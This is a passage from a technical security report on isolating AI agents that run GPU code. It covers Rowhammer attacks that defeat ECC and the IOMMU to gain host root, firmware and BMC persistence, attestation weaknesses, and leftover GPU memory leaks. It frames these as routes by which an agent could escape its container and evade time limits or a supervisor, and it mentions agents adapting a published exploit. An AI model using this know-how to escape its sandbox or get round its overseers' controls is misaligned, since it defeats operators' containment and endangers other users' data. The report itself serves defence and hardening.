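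An attacker who controls the page tables can also do serious harm without accessing anything outside the GPU. Lin and colleagues recovered another process's private cryptographic key in 44 of 1,000 runs. In another experiment, they disabled a single branch instruction in the copy of NVIDIA's mathematics library held in GPU memory. The accuracy of five image classifiers fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, while their running times changed by less than 7%. Someone monitoring only speed and crashes would probably have missed the attack. The IOMMU doesn't protect against these attacks, because the data never leaves the GPU.

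### One, two and three flipped bits

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits that let the hardware detect and correct some errors. A simple version stores each bit four times, so that 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111.

| Bits flipped | Memory now holds | What the hardware does |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0001 | Restores 0000, the only valid value one flip away |
| Two | 0011 | Reports an error, because 0000 and 1111 are equally close |
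| Three | 0111 | Changes it to 1111, which is wrong, and records a successful repair |

Practical codes need far fewer extra bits, but the kind NVIDIA uses has the same limits. It corrects one flip and detects two, but can mishandle three. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) inferred from tests on an RTX A6000 that one byte of code protects each 16 bytes of data. When three bits flipped within such a block, the hardware mistakenly flipped a fourth and let the program continue.

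ECC uses one byte for every 16, which takes up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 of the RTX A6000's 48 gigabytes. It can also slow programs by up to 10%. The GPUBreach team found two cloud providers that left ECC off by default on RTX A6000 and A4000 machines. The provider that rented cards to the GPUThor team did not let customers turn it on, so they could not follow NVIDIA's advice to enable it.

ECC stopped the attacks that preceded GPUThor because they caused so few bit flips that two or three were unlikely to fall within the same 16 bytes.

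### GPUThor with error correction on

GPUThor, which the Toronto group published in August 2026, removed that protection by causing far more flips. With ECC off, four workstation card models (the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000) produced about 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte. The highest published figure that Lin and colleagues cite for DDR4, a type of CPU memory, is 550,000. They also repeated a GPUBreach-style attack on the four cards with ECC off, and it took about a minute on each, including the search for a weak cell. With GPUHammer's method, the same attack took almost 22 hours on the RTX A6000.

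The four models together had 387 cases of two flips within the same 16 bytes and two cases of three. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double flips and both triple flips. ECC was off on these cards, so the counts indicate what it would have had to handle but don't measure how often it fails.

To see how ECC failed, the team turned it on for the one card they owned, an RTX A6000. Across four memory banks, they caused 94 errors that the hardware detected but could not correct, and one that it silently miscorrected. They used the silent error to get root on the host with both ECC and the IOMMU on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports a root shell with ECC on for all four models, but the team demonstrated this only on the A6000. One silent error on one card refutes the claim that ECC prevents the attack, but gives only a very uncertain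 estimate of how often an attacker would succeed.

The driver stops every program on the card after a detected error, but this takes about 10 milliseconds. During that time, code on the GPU can keep using the corrupted data, including a corrupted page table. Lin and colleagues judged 26 of the 94 errors suitable for an attack. Once they controlled the page table, they gained root in less than a millisecond. This worked only with the IOMMU off, because the GPUBreach route around it was hard to complete before the driver stopped the programs.

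Finding suitable flips on the ECC-protected card took about four days. The final stage took under two minutes.

An attacker who only wants to cause disruption has an easier task. Each detected error on these cards kills all the programs on the GPU and forces a reset. The GPUThor team caused about one error an hour, while TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) gives one every two hours. The team estimated that the hourly rate would make a cloud machine unavailable 22.7% of the time. After nine such errors in one bank, which took 18 hours, the card marked itself as eligible for replacement. An agent could therefore destroy other people's unsaved work and cause an operator to return a card as faulty without escaping its container.

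The host settings differ enough between the attacks to matter when choosing defences.

| Attack | Cards on which flips occurred | ECC | IOMMU | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | Off | Not involved | Damaged a model's weights |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | Off | Off | Read and wrote all host memory |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | Off | Off | Root on the host |
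| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | Off | On | Root on the host |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | On, for the A6000 | On | Root on the host |

### Cards that have not flipped

All of the cards in the table are NVIDIA Ampere cards with GDDR6, but other cards with that combination may not be vulnerable. The GPUThor team found no flips on two of them, a laptop RTX 3080 and an A10. They also found none on newer GDDR6 cards such as the L4 and L40, on an RTX 4090 with GDDR6X, or on an A30 with HBM2. Tom's Hardware reports that tests on GDDR7 cards were also unsuccessful.

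*GPUHammer* explains that NVIDIA uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM) only in server GPUs, including the cards that train the largest models. None of the five attacks has worked on a GPU with HBM, so an operator choosing hardware for untrusted code has good reason to prefer one to a workstation card with GDDR6.

Hu and colleagues cite earlier work that found Rowhammer flips in HBM2 chips, so HBM cannot be assumed immune. According to the GPUBreach team's summary, NVIDIA's 2025 notice lists the Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell generations as possibly affected. A failed test is also weak evidence that a card is safe. The published rate for the RTX A6000 rose from 16 flips per gigabyte in 2025 to 114,488 in 2026 because researchers found better methods. A method that works on Ampere may fail on newer cards only because their defences choose which rows to refresh differently.

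These five studies tested only NVIDIA GPUs. AMD's GPUs, Google's TPUs and other accelerators also rely on memory and drivers, but an attacker would need to find weak cells and useful tables on each design.

### NVIDIA's notice and the attack code

The Toronto group reported GPUThor to NVIDIA on 29 April 2026, and NVIDIA issued a notice on 21 August, according to The Next Web. According to OSG (2026), NVIDIA recommends that operators turn on ECC and the IOMMU together, use data-centre products where they need more assurance, monitor memory errors and unexpected resets, and review how users share GPUs. OSG adds that a driver update alone does not fully fix the problem.

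According to OSG's summary, NVIDIA advises that a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the route to the host. The IOMMU does limit it by stopping the attack that uses detected errors, which forces an attacker to wait for a much rarer silent error. But GPUThor gained root with the IOMMU on, so "block" is too strong.

The flaw has no CVE number, so vulnerability scanners that rely on CVE numbers will not flag affected cards, and operators have to check their GPU models against the published list. OSG recommends starting with GDDR6 cards, shared machines and machines where users can run arbitrary GPU code. OSG's own pool has included A10 and RTX 2080 Ti cards, which use GDDR6 but are not among the cards NVIDIA has confirmed as vulnerable.

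GPUThor states that its code "will be available" in a public repository, and The Next Web and TechRadar both gave 15 November 2026 as the planned date. Operators should plan as though attackers have the code. Code for GDDRHammer and GPUBreach is already public, so withholding GPUThor's would only modestly protect a machine with ECC off.

Designers of sandboxes for AI agents should treat a published attack with working code as a realistic threat, even if it is complex. Complexity is less of an obstacle to an agent, which can repeat a tedious search for days, and OpenAI's agents had already adapted a published exploit to the machine they were on. Kaspersky, a security company, is less concerned and considers GPUThor complex and largely theoretical. These papers do describe laboratory attacks, and a criminal who wants access to an office network has easier ways in.

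### A machine with only one user

Rowhammer attacks on the host need no second user, so giving an agent a whole GPU on a machine that nobody else uses does not prevent them. The agent corrupts its own page table, on its own card, and uses it to attack the kernel that is supposed to contain it. Dedicated hardware is aimed at the usual concern about GPU isolation, which is that one customer might read another's data on a shared GPU.

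Giving an agent sole use of a GPU may even make an attack easier, because the driver then places memory in a repeatable way and the agent can predict where a corrupted entry will point. GPUThor relies on this in its attack with ECC on.

A coding agent might run as an unprivileged user in a container on a workstation with an RTX A6000, with ECC off and the IOMMU on. The container exposes only the necessary GPU device files, and the operator has installed every driver update. GPUBreach succeeded under essentially these conditions, on the driver versions its developers tested. If the same machine holds the operator's passwords or signing keys, giving the agent access to the GPU could expose them.

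An endpoint or passthrough to a virtual machine reduces this risk, as it does the risk from other flaws in the driver. If the agent must run GPU code in a container, the operator should turn on ECC and the IOMMU, choose a card on which nobody has produced bit flips, and keep secrets off the machine.

A time limit on the grant offers only partial protection. A limit of a few hours would interrupt the four-day search on the card with ECC on, but the attack with ECC off took much less time than that. Weak cells stay in the same places on a card, so an agent that kept its notes could probably continue the search under its next grant. Assigning a different card each time would make those notes less useful.

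### Newer memory, stronger correction and a less trusting driver

Replacing older cards should make attacks harder but may not eliminate them. GDDR7 and HBM3 support error correction inside the memory chips, and newer standards include refresh management, which gives a chip extra time to refresh rows when activity is high. But researchers have already defeated in-chip correction in DDR5, a recent type of CPU memory, by causing several flips at once. Refresh management can also leak information, and *Not so Refreshing* demonstrates side-channel attacks on GPUs that exploit it.

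Some newer server GPUs, starting with the A100, can confine a detected memory error to the program that triggered it. This would spare other users most of the resets that GPUThor caused, but it does not help with silent errors, which the hardware does not detect.

Stronger error correction could handle more flips per block, but it would use more memory and slow the GPU further, and nobody has measured these effects well on GPUs. The Toronto group also proposes message authentication codes for page table entries. The hardware would compute a short code from each entry and a secret key, store it, and check it before using the entry. An attacker who flipped bits at random would almost never produce an entry with a matching code, however many bits changed. Page tables are tiny compared with the data they map, so protecting them alone should take much less memory and time than protecting all of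 memory. But it would need new hardware and leave model weights and other users' data exposed to flips.

Operators cannot add any of this to a card they already own, but NVIDIA could change its driver. Lin and colleagues recommend that the driver treat everything the GPU writes as untrusted. The driver would copy each message into memory the GPU cannot reach, then check every length and index in the copy before using it. Copying has to come first, or a compromised GPU could change a number after the driver checked it.

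Better checks in the driver would close the route that GPUBreach and GPUThor used to reach the host with the IOMMU on, if NVIDIA's developers found every place that needs one. They would probably slow the system only slightly, because the driver's messages are a tiny part of the traffic between the GPU and the host. When the Toronto group reported GPUBreach in November 2025, NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice. The group later reused the same host attack for GPUThor, so the driver on their test machine evidently still lacked at least some of the checks. Better checks would not protect a host whose IOMMU is off, or other processes' data on the GPU.

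The driver could also keep page tables well away from memory that users control, so that hammering user memory would not disturb the page tables. Hu and colleagues recommend this too, but warn that rows with neighbouring addresses are not always neighbours on the chip, so a gap between addresses may not be a physical gap. Turning off unified memory, which GPUBreach also suggests, is a weaker measure. It stops the GPUBreach attack, but GDDRHammer worked with the driver's standard 2-megabyte pages and did not need the smaller ones that unified memory provides.

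Until such changes arrive, monitoring gives an operator some warning. A sudden rise in corrected errors while an agent is using a card is a reason to stop the agent and investigate. But GPUThor reports that the counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and that a silent error does not trigger the repair that retires a damaged row. An unprivileged program can also read the counter, so an attacker can use it to learn which cells are weak.

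## Firmware, resets and device attestation

When an operator reassigns a GPU from one agent to another, changes that the first agent made may still be on it. Rowhammer damage to a page table disappears when the driver builds a new table, but altered firmware could stay on the card for years.

| State that can outlast a user | Example on an NVIDIA GPU | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Device memory | A program's matrices | Software overwrites it, or the card loses power |
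| Configuration registers | Settings the driver writes at start-up | A reset normally restores the defaults |
| Firmware loaded at start-up | The main program of the GPU System Processor | A reset, after which the driver loads it again |
| Flash and similar storage | The VBIOS, which is the card's own start-up firmware | Someone has to rewrite it |
| Fuses | The card's secret identity key | Nothing |

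### Who supplies the GPU's firmware

In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) worked out how NVIDIA's H100 server GPU starts up. They instrumented the open-source driver and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. The firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP) comes with the driver, and the GPU loads it in four steps.

1. A small security processor on the GPU starts first and has its own firmware checked by code built into the chip.
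2. The driver places two GSP firmware images in host memory and sends the security processor the address and signature of the first.
3. The security processor copies the first image, checks NVIDIA's signature and lets the image run.
4. The first image copies the second into GPU memory, checks its signature and starts the GSP with it.

Copying the firmware image out of host memory before checking it matters because an attacker could otherwise change the image after it had passed. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that the hardware then prevents changes to the loaded firmware until the next reset.

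With passthrough, the guest runs the driver in the second step. An agent that controls the guest kernel can therefore choose which images to send, and only the signature check stops it from running its own code on the GSP. It might also send an old but genuine image with a known flaw. NVIDIA counts such rollback attacks among the threats its confidential computing mode covers.

A signature shows who issued the firmware, but signed firmware can still mishandle hostile input. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command that the driver can send to the GSP, and a hostile guest kernel can send any of them.

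### The management controller

Most GPU servers contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets technicians manage the machine remotely. It has its own network connection and can turn the server on and off and update its firmware, including the GPUs' firmware on many systems. It keeps running when the main processor is off, so restarting the server does not restart the BMC.

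An agent in a container or VM should have no route to the BMC. An agent that gains root on the host may be able to reach it, because many servers connect the host and the BMC internally. CVE-2024-54085, published in March 2025, let attackers bypass authentication in AMI's MegaRAC, BMC software that several server makers use. The bypass also worked over the internal connection. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in June 2025. Two Supermicro flaws from the same year, CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198, let an attacker get a crafted firmware image past the BMC's validation.

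Criminals have already used BMC firmware to persist on servers. In 2021 the security company Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, malware that infected the management firmware of HPE servers and blocked updates while showing them as successful. Persistence in GPU firmware is more a concern than a demonstrated result. Gu and colleagues assume that an attacker who controls the host may try to flash the VBIOS, but the Rowhammer attacks on NVIDIA cards corrupted memory, not firmware.

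Ordinary faults can also leave old firmware in place. NVIDIA's *Known Issues* describes a GPU firmware recovery package that fails an integrity check, so the update tool rejects it and the GPU keeps its earlier version. After an update, an operator should check which version is running, preferably by a method that malicious firmware cannot fake.

### What a reset reaches

A PCIe card can contain several functions, such as a GPU and its audio controller. A function-level reset restarts only one of them. A bus reset restarts every device below a bridge. A full power cycle cuts the card's power, which empties its ordinary memory.

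The PCIe standard requires a function-level reset to leave no readable secrets from the previous use, but a particular card may not meet this requirement. Linux kernel documentation explains how to trigger a reset but not what each device erases. A user with root on the host can reset a device by writing 1 to its "reset" file. Another file, "reset_method", lists the available methods, and writing an empty string to it turns resets off for that device. Operators who rely on resets should check that they haven't been turned off.

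A bus reset can interrupt other people's work because it affects every device below the bridge. Resetting one GPU can also disrupt others linked to it. According to AMD's *GPU reset behavior on XGMI systems*, the effects on cards joined by XGMI, AMD's high-speed link, depend on the GPU generation, reset method, firmware and connections. Programs on an affected GPU lose their memory allocations and loaded code, so they have to allocate memory and load the code again.

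None of these resets repairs flash, and a reset can activate a stored change. Gu and colleagues report that an NVIDIA GPU can store its confidential computing setting in a memory chip on the card and apply it only after the next reset. If a previous user changed that setting, the reset meant to clean the card would activate the change.

The operator should reset the card from the host after the agent's VM has stopped, because a hostile guest could skip a reset or falsely report one. The reset clears temporary state, and the operator can then check the firmware before anyone else uses the card.

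### Attestation, step by step

Attestation lets a device prove what firmware it is running. An NVIDIA GPU that supports it has a secret key, burned into fuses during manufacture, that software cannot read.

1. The verifier, a program that decides whether to trust the GPU, sends it a random number as a challenge.
2. The GPU measures its firmware and settings by computing a hash of each, a short code that changes if the contents change.
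3. It signs a report containing the measurements and the challenge. Its signing key depends on both the fused secret and the firmware it loaded.
4. The verifier follows a chain of certificates from the signing key to NVIDIA, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any have been revoked. It uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.
5. It reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report, downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for them, and compares these with the measurements.

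If an attacker records a good report on Monday, alters the firmware, and sends the old report on Tuesday, the verifier rejects it because Tuesday's challenge is different.

The verifier looks up reference values for the version the GPU reports, so an outdated version with a known flaw could still match its own reference values. Operators should therefore also set a minimum version.

A GPU can fail attestation without having been attacked. Some Hopper GPUs can permanently disable a faulty memory channel by altering fuses, which changes their measurements. NVIDIA warns that drivers older than r550.127.05 do not recognise this repair, so attestation fails on a healthy card. Operators should keep a card that fails away from users until they know the cause.

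NVIDIA's usual design runs the verifier inside the customer's VM. That suits a customer who distrusts the host, but an agent that controls the VM could alter the verifier to approve anything. Nertney and Mandakolathur recommend that the host also attest its hardware before creating any VMs. An operator running agents should rely on this host check and repeat it between users.

A GPU that passes attestation can still be compromised later. GPUBreach corrupted page tables in memory after start-up, so an attestation report that measures firmware would probably have looked normal.

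### Confidential computing on Hopper and Blackwell

Confidential computing protects a VM from the machine that hosts it. The CPU encrypts the VM's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. A hospital could use a confidential VM to run a model on patient records in a rented data centre without letting the cloud company's administrators read the records.

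NVIDIA extended this protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation. The operator passes the whole GPU to the confidential VM, but the GPU cannot read the VM's encrypted memory directly, so each side writes encrypted data to a shared area of host memory, called a bounce buffer, and the other reads and decrypts it. The GPU also blocks direct access to the protected region of its memory and to most of its registers.

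Gu and colleagues tested the block on register access by reading the H100's 16-megabyte register space four bytes at a time. With confidential computing off, 7.94% of the reads returned non-zero values, compared with only 1,042 of about 4.2 million when it was on. NVIDIA has not published what those 1,042 registers do.

The driver encrypted the contents of its commands to the GSP but left their queue information readable and open to changes, so a hostile host might reorder, repeat or drop commands. The time taken by large transfers also gave some indication of their size. The researchers reported these findings to NVIDIA. These flaws weaken a customer's protection from the host but don't give an agent inside the VM a new way to escape.

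*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that Hopper does not encrypt the GPU's high-bandwidth memory or its NVLink traffic, and that Blackwell, the next generation, was designed to encrypt both. The paper does not measure the overhead of this added encryption because no Blackwell cloud machines were available for the study.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes confidential computing as protecting prompts, outputs and model weights on the CPU, in GPU memory and on the links between them. The GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds.

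NVIDIA also encrypts traffic between the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell and its external memory chips. Encryption does not stop Rowhammer from flipping bits, but it might make it harder for an attacker to change data in a chosen way, if one flipped bit scrambles a whole block when the GPU decrypts it.

### Direct access under TDISP

Bounce buffers are slow because software has to encrypt and copy everything that passes through them. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) is a standard for establishing trust between a confidential VM and a device so that the device can access the VM's private memory directly. A related standard, IDE, encrypts the PCIe link in hardware.

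When the host assigns a GPU to a VM under TDISP, a trusted component on the CPU side contacts a security manager inside the GPU, checks the GPU's identity and measurements, and passes the evidence to the VM. The VM then decides whether to accept the GPU. If it does, the GPU can use DMA on the VM's private memory, but the IOMMU still limits the GPU to its assigned pages.

The CPU, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support the arrangement. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA's release notes for driver 590 still listed only bounce buffers for Hopper and Blackwell. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added initial support for link encryption and device authentication.

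TDISP does little to protect an operator from an agent. It gives the agent's GPU more access to the agent's own VM, and the IOMMU has to keep that GPU out of everyone else's memory with or without TDISP.

### Protecting the host from the agent

Confidential computing treats the host as the possible attacker and trusts the software inside the VM, including any agent running there. Agent isolation makes the opposite assumption. Gu and colleagues note that the confidential VM has full power to configure the GPU, so anyone who compromises the VM also undermines the GPU's protections.

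| Part of the design | Protects a workload from its host | Protects the host and other users from an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted VM memory | Yes | No, and it stops the host from inspecting the agent's memory |
| Encrypted transfers to the GPU | Yes | No |
| Blocked registers and GPU memory | Yes | Perhaps a little, because the guest also loses some direct access |
| Signed firmware | Yes | Yes |
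| Attestation | Yes | Yes, if the verifier is outside the agent's VM |
| Erasing keys and memory at a reset | Yes | Yes, for the GPU's next user |

GPU passthrough keeps a driver flaw away from the host's kernel, whether the VM is confidential or ordinary. Confidential mode turns off the GPU's performance counters, which removes one source of leaks but also disables the profiler that a tuning agent may need. NVIDIA offers a development mode that turns the counters back on.

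Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA works with cloud companies to ensure that a malicious customer cannot leave a GPU unusable for the next customer, but they give no test results. Such results would be useful because GPUThor caused a workstation card to mark itself as eligible for replacement. Hopper and Blackwell server GPUs use different memory, so that finding may not apply to them.

Encryption is more useful to an operator when it protects something other than the agent. An agent that takes over the host should still be unable to read a neighbour's confidential VM, though it could shut that VM down. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the supervisor, the program that enforces an agent's rules. It runs the agent in one confidential VM and the supervisor in another, and the supervisor handles and logs all the agent's network and file access.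 The agent should be unable to rewrite the rules even if it has full control of its own kernel and works with a hostile host.

In a prototype built with OpenShell on Arm's version of confidential computing, network throughput fell by 51% to 70%, which the developers expect to matter little for typical agent tasks. The design assumes that the agent's VM has only two external connections, one for network traffic and one for files, both leading to the supervisor. A passed-through GPU would add a third, and anything the agent sent over it would bypass the supervisor.

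### TEE.fail and the vendors' replies

Attestation is only as trustworthy as the keys that sign the reports. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted one of those keys from an Intel server that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. They built an interposer, a circuit board that sits between the CPU and a DDR5 memory module and records the traffic. It cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had estimated about $170,000 for such a set-up.

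The recorded data was encrypted, but Intel's method always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. The researchers built a dictionary of ciphertexts for known values and used it to work out the key while the CPU was signing. With the key, they could sign false reports that any computer was a genuine confidential VM. They also extracted a signing key from a confidential VM on a recent AMD processor.

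Chuang and colleagues passed NVIDIA's attestation check without breaking the GPU, by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer as their own. The workloads they ran had no confidential protection. A fresh challenge cannot prevent this substitution, because an attacker can forward the challenge to the other GPU and return its answer. The verifier also needs proof that the GPU is attached to the VM in question, and the attack removed that proof by forging the CPU report.

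Intel and AMD do not plan to fix the problem. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) treats physical attacks of this type as out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) offers no mitigation for the same reason. Both notices are dated 28 October 2025. Two months earlier, Nertney and Mandakolathur had listed protection against interposers on PCIe and DDR memory as a goal of NVIDIA's confidential computing. NVIDIA excludes only "sophisticated physical attacks", which is a poor description of attacks using a device that hobbyists can build from second-hand parts.

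The TEE.fail attack requires installing a circuit board, which an agent cannot do from inside a container, so it changes little for an operator who attests GPUs in a locked server room. It matters much more to someone who relies on an attestation report when sending secrets to a rented machine. Chuang and colleagues describe two defences now in development: proving that the hardware is in a secure data centre, and accepting reports only from CPUs known to be in one.

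## Data left behind in accelerator memory

A GPU can pass attestation and still hold the previous user's data. Leftover data is data that one process wrote and another can read because the memory was reassigned without being cleared. Suppose a model server releases a 2-megabyte page containing part of a medical question, and the driver assigns that page to an agent without clearing it. If the agent reads the page before overwriting it, the agent gets that part of the question.

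In this example, the page now belongs to the agent, so no address check has failed. A Rowhammer attack on a page table, by contrast, gives a process access to memory that the driver never assigned to it. Leftover data also lets an attacker read another user's values directly, whereas a timing signal only lets the attacker infer something about that user's work.

| Place | What it holds | When another process might read it |
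|---|---|---|
| Main device memory, also called global memory | Model weights, prompts and results | After the driver reassigns a page |
| Local memory, a small, fast store in each of the GPU's compute units | Pieces of matrices that a program uses repeatedly | When the next program starts on that unit |
| Registers | The numbers a program is working on at that moment | When the next program receives the same registers |
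| Caches | Copies of recently used main memory | Normally only through timing, because reads still go through address translation |

CUDA's name for local memory is "shared memory", because the threads running together on one unit share it.

Operating systems have long ensured that a process reading newly allocated CPU memory sees zeros instead of the previous contents. *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016) points out that GPUs gave no such guarantee. In an experiment on NVIDIA hardware in *CUDA Leaks* (2013), one process used and released several 64-kilobyte blocks of the GPU's main memory, and a second process allocated the same amount and recovered all the contents. According to *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* (2018), resetting the GPU did not prevent such leaks, but a hard reboot did.

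### LeftoverLocals

In the best-known recent case, Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) disclosed that GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm and AMD did not clear local memory between programs (CVE-2023-4969).

*LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) describes a test for the flaw that uses two programs. The writer fills local memory with a recognisable number, such as 123. The listener reserves local memory and, without writing to it, copies its contents into its own main memory, where it can search for 123. GPUs generally run one such program to completion before starting the next, so the listener can start on a compute unit just after the writer has finished. The test worked between processes and between Docker containers. The listener needs fewer than ten lines of GPU code and only ordinary permission to run GPU programs, which any agent granted a shared GPU has.

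The researchers then replaced the writer with a chatbot. They ran a 7-billion-parameter model with llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT. This card has 84 compute units with 65,536 bytes of local memory each, so one run of the listener can copy about 5.5 megabytes. Running the listener once for each of the model's 33 layers yields about 181 megabytes per query.

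The 181 megabytes cover only a small part of the computation, but they are enough to recover the victim's output. About 80 megabytes are model weights, which is enough to identify which public model the victim is running. The attacker can then download that model. Its last layer turns a list of numbers into the next token (a word or part of a word). This layer's weights take up 128 megabytes, but its input is only about 4 kilobytes and fits entirely in local memory. With the stolen input and the downloaded weights, the attacker can repeat the final calculation and get the same token as the victim.

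The reconstructed answer was readable, but some tokens appeared twice or not at all because the listener had run at the wrong moment. Others were wrong but related, such as "Facebook" where the real answer named a different company. Sorensen and Khlaaf report no error rate. They replaced llama.cpp's code for one type of multiplication with a more typical version that keeps the whole input in local memory. They write that a more complex attack would work on the original code, but they didn't demonstrate it. The leak doesn't depend on this change or on the victim using a public model.

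### Patches, and AMD's optional mode

The researchers tested devices from seven vendors, and Google later found the flaw on some Imagination GPUs that they had not tested.

| Vendor | Finding | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Leaked on A12, A14 and M2 devices | Included in the A17 and M3 processors; by January 2024 an A12 iPad also seemed fixed, but an M2 MacBook Air still leaked |
| Qualcomm | Leaked on two phones | Firmware 2.07, for some devices |
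| AMD | Leaked on desktop cards and an integrated GPU | An optional operating mode, from May 2024 |
| Imagination | No leak in the researchers' test, but Google found affected GPUs | Driver kit 23.3, from December 2023 |
| NVIDIA and Arm | Both said their devices were not affected | None needed |
| Intel | No leak in the researchers' tests | None announced |

Apple's statement about its newer processors, published by CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, does not mention fixes for older ones.

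AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a mode that stops processes from running in parallel on the GPU and clears registers between them. The mode is off by default because it slows machines that would otherwise run several processes at once. *AMDGPU Process Isolation*, in the Linux kernel documentation, adds that the mode also clears local memory and can apply to individual partitions of a GPU. An administrator turns it on by writing 1 to a file called "enforce_isolation". Writing to another file runs the clearing program once, which would suit an operator who gives a whole GPU to one agent at a time.

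AMD was still releasing fixes in 2026. Its bulletin *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*, which covers a related flaw with the same remedy, lists drivers for embedded processors dated 31 January 2026. Debian's *CVE-2023-4969* marks the current release, trixie, as fixed and the previous one, bookworm, as vulnerable, with a note that the issue is minor. Ubuntu's *CVE-2023-4969* (2024) has "fix deferred" against every release it lists, but the page was last updated in July 2024. Keshri (2023) opened Red Hat's record, *CVE-2023-4969 hw*, before the public disclosure, and its status was still "NEW" in September 2025.

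Debian's "fixed" status refers to a firmware package, not to whether AMD's isolation mode is on. An operator who lets agents share an AMD GPU should therefore check the "enforce_isolation" file on each machine.

### Registers on NVIDIA, Apple and Qualcomm GPUs

LeftoverLocals does not affect NVIDIA GPUs, but their registers can still leak data. In *Whispering Pixels*, Pustelnik, Sass and Seifert (2024) recovered register values left by earlier programs on Apple, NVIDIA and Qualcomm GPUs. On NVIDIA GPUs, they could recover only values that the earlier program had also written to memory, and only half of those.

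That was enough to recover text from GPT-2, an early language model. The model's first step adds a list of numbers for each token to another list for the token's position. Combining 50,257 tokens with 1,024 positions gives about 51 million possible results, so the researchers could look up each leaked fragment in a precomputed table. In their experiments, this identified every token correctly and took 22.5 seconds per token. Larger models have a similar first step, but the researchers tested only GPT-2.

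The attack requires handwritten GPU machine code, because the compilers examined never produce a program that reads an unset register. This is an obstacle for a web page but not for an agent whose task is to tune GPU code. All three vendors reproduced the problem and said they were working on fixes.

Data left in a GPU's main memory, called global memory, can also leak. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-36353* (2025) describes a flaw, with a severity score of 6.5, that let a process read such data.

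### Who can clear memory, and when

| Who clears it | When | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware or firmware | When a new program receives registers or local memory | Only the vendor can add it |
| Driver | Before reassigning main memory, or between processes | It cannot tell apart the users of one process |
| Framework or compiler | Before a program's first read | An attacker who writes GPU code directly can avoid it |
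| The victim's program | Before it finishes | Every GPU function that handles private data has to do it |

WebGPU, which lets web pages use the GPU, relies on clearing memory before it is first read. This works because a page can reach the GPU only through the browser. An agent with its own device handle can bypass any framework, so the operator needs the driver or hardware to clear the memory, or the victim process to clear its own data when it finishes.

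A program can clear its local memory by writing zeros over it as its last step. Compilers often delete these writes because nothing in the program reads the zeros afterwards, so the programmer has to prevent this. Most developers also call libraries whose GPU code they have never seen and can't easily change.

The driver has to clear memory before another program can read it. Sorensen and Khlaaf found that Mesa, an open-source graphics driver for AMD GPUs, did clear local memory after each computation, but used a separate GPU program to do it. An attacker's program could be queued between the two and read the data before it was cleared. To prevent this, the GPU has to run the computation and the clearing as one step that no other program can interrupt.

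NVIDIA's driver seems to clear freed pages of a GPU's main memory before reusing them. A reply in *16GB cudaMalloc() on A10 (24GB) takes ~300-400ms after previous cudaFree*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, cites a slide from an NVIDIA presentation for this. In another thread, *Memory cleared after cudaFree*, a reply warns programmers that newly allocated memory isn't guaranteed to contain zeros. An operator can check by running a program that writes data to GPU memory in one container and a program that looks for that data in another, and should repeat the check after driver updates. Finding nothing is only weak evidence that the driver clears memory, because the second program may not have received the same memory.

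### How long clearing takes

The minimum time to clear memory is its size divided by the speed at which the GPU can write to it. An NVIDIA A10 has 24 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 600 gigabytes per second, so clearing the whole card should take at least 24 ÷ 600 = 0.04 seconds.

Clearing may take much longer in practice. The forum user waited 300 to 400 milliseconds to allocate 16 gigabytes that had just been freed, and replies attributed the delay to clearing. Clearing 16 gigabytes at full bandwidth would take 27 milliseconds. If clearing accounts for the whole delay, the driver cleared memory at 40 to 53 gigabytes per second and would take about half a second to clear the full card. That is negligible between ten-minute jobs, but it would add about 50% to a one-second benchmark that used all the memory. Most short tests use far less.

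Local memory is tiny by comparison. If each compute unit can write 128 bytes per clock cycle at 2 gigahertz, it can clear 64 kilobytes in about a quarter of a microsecond, and all the units can do this at once. This is consistent with AMD's expectation that clearing will add less overhead than running processes one at a time.

Clearing GPU memory leaves copies of prompts in the computer's ordinary memory, called host memory. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) examined programs that run language models on personal computers. Overwriting the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed, changed response times by less than 0.6%. But prompts also remained in host memory, even when the GPU did part of the work. The researchers recovered nine marked test prompts from host memory after one request to a 9-billion-parameter model, and all 16 after two more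 requests. Clearing memory inside the serving software removed only about 29% of the recoverable copies, although these made up 69% of the readable text. To exploit this, an agent would need access to the server's host memory. A sandbox should deny that access, but a driver exploit could provide it.

### Many users in one process

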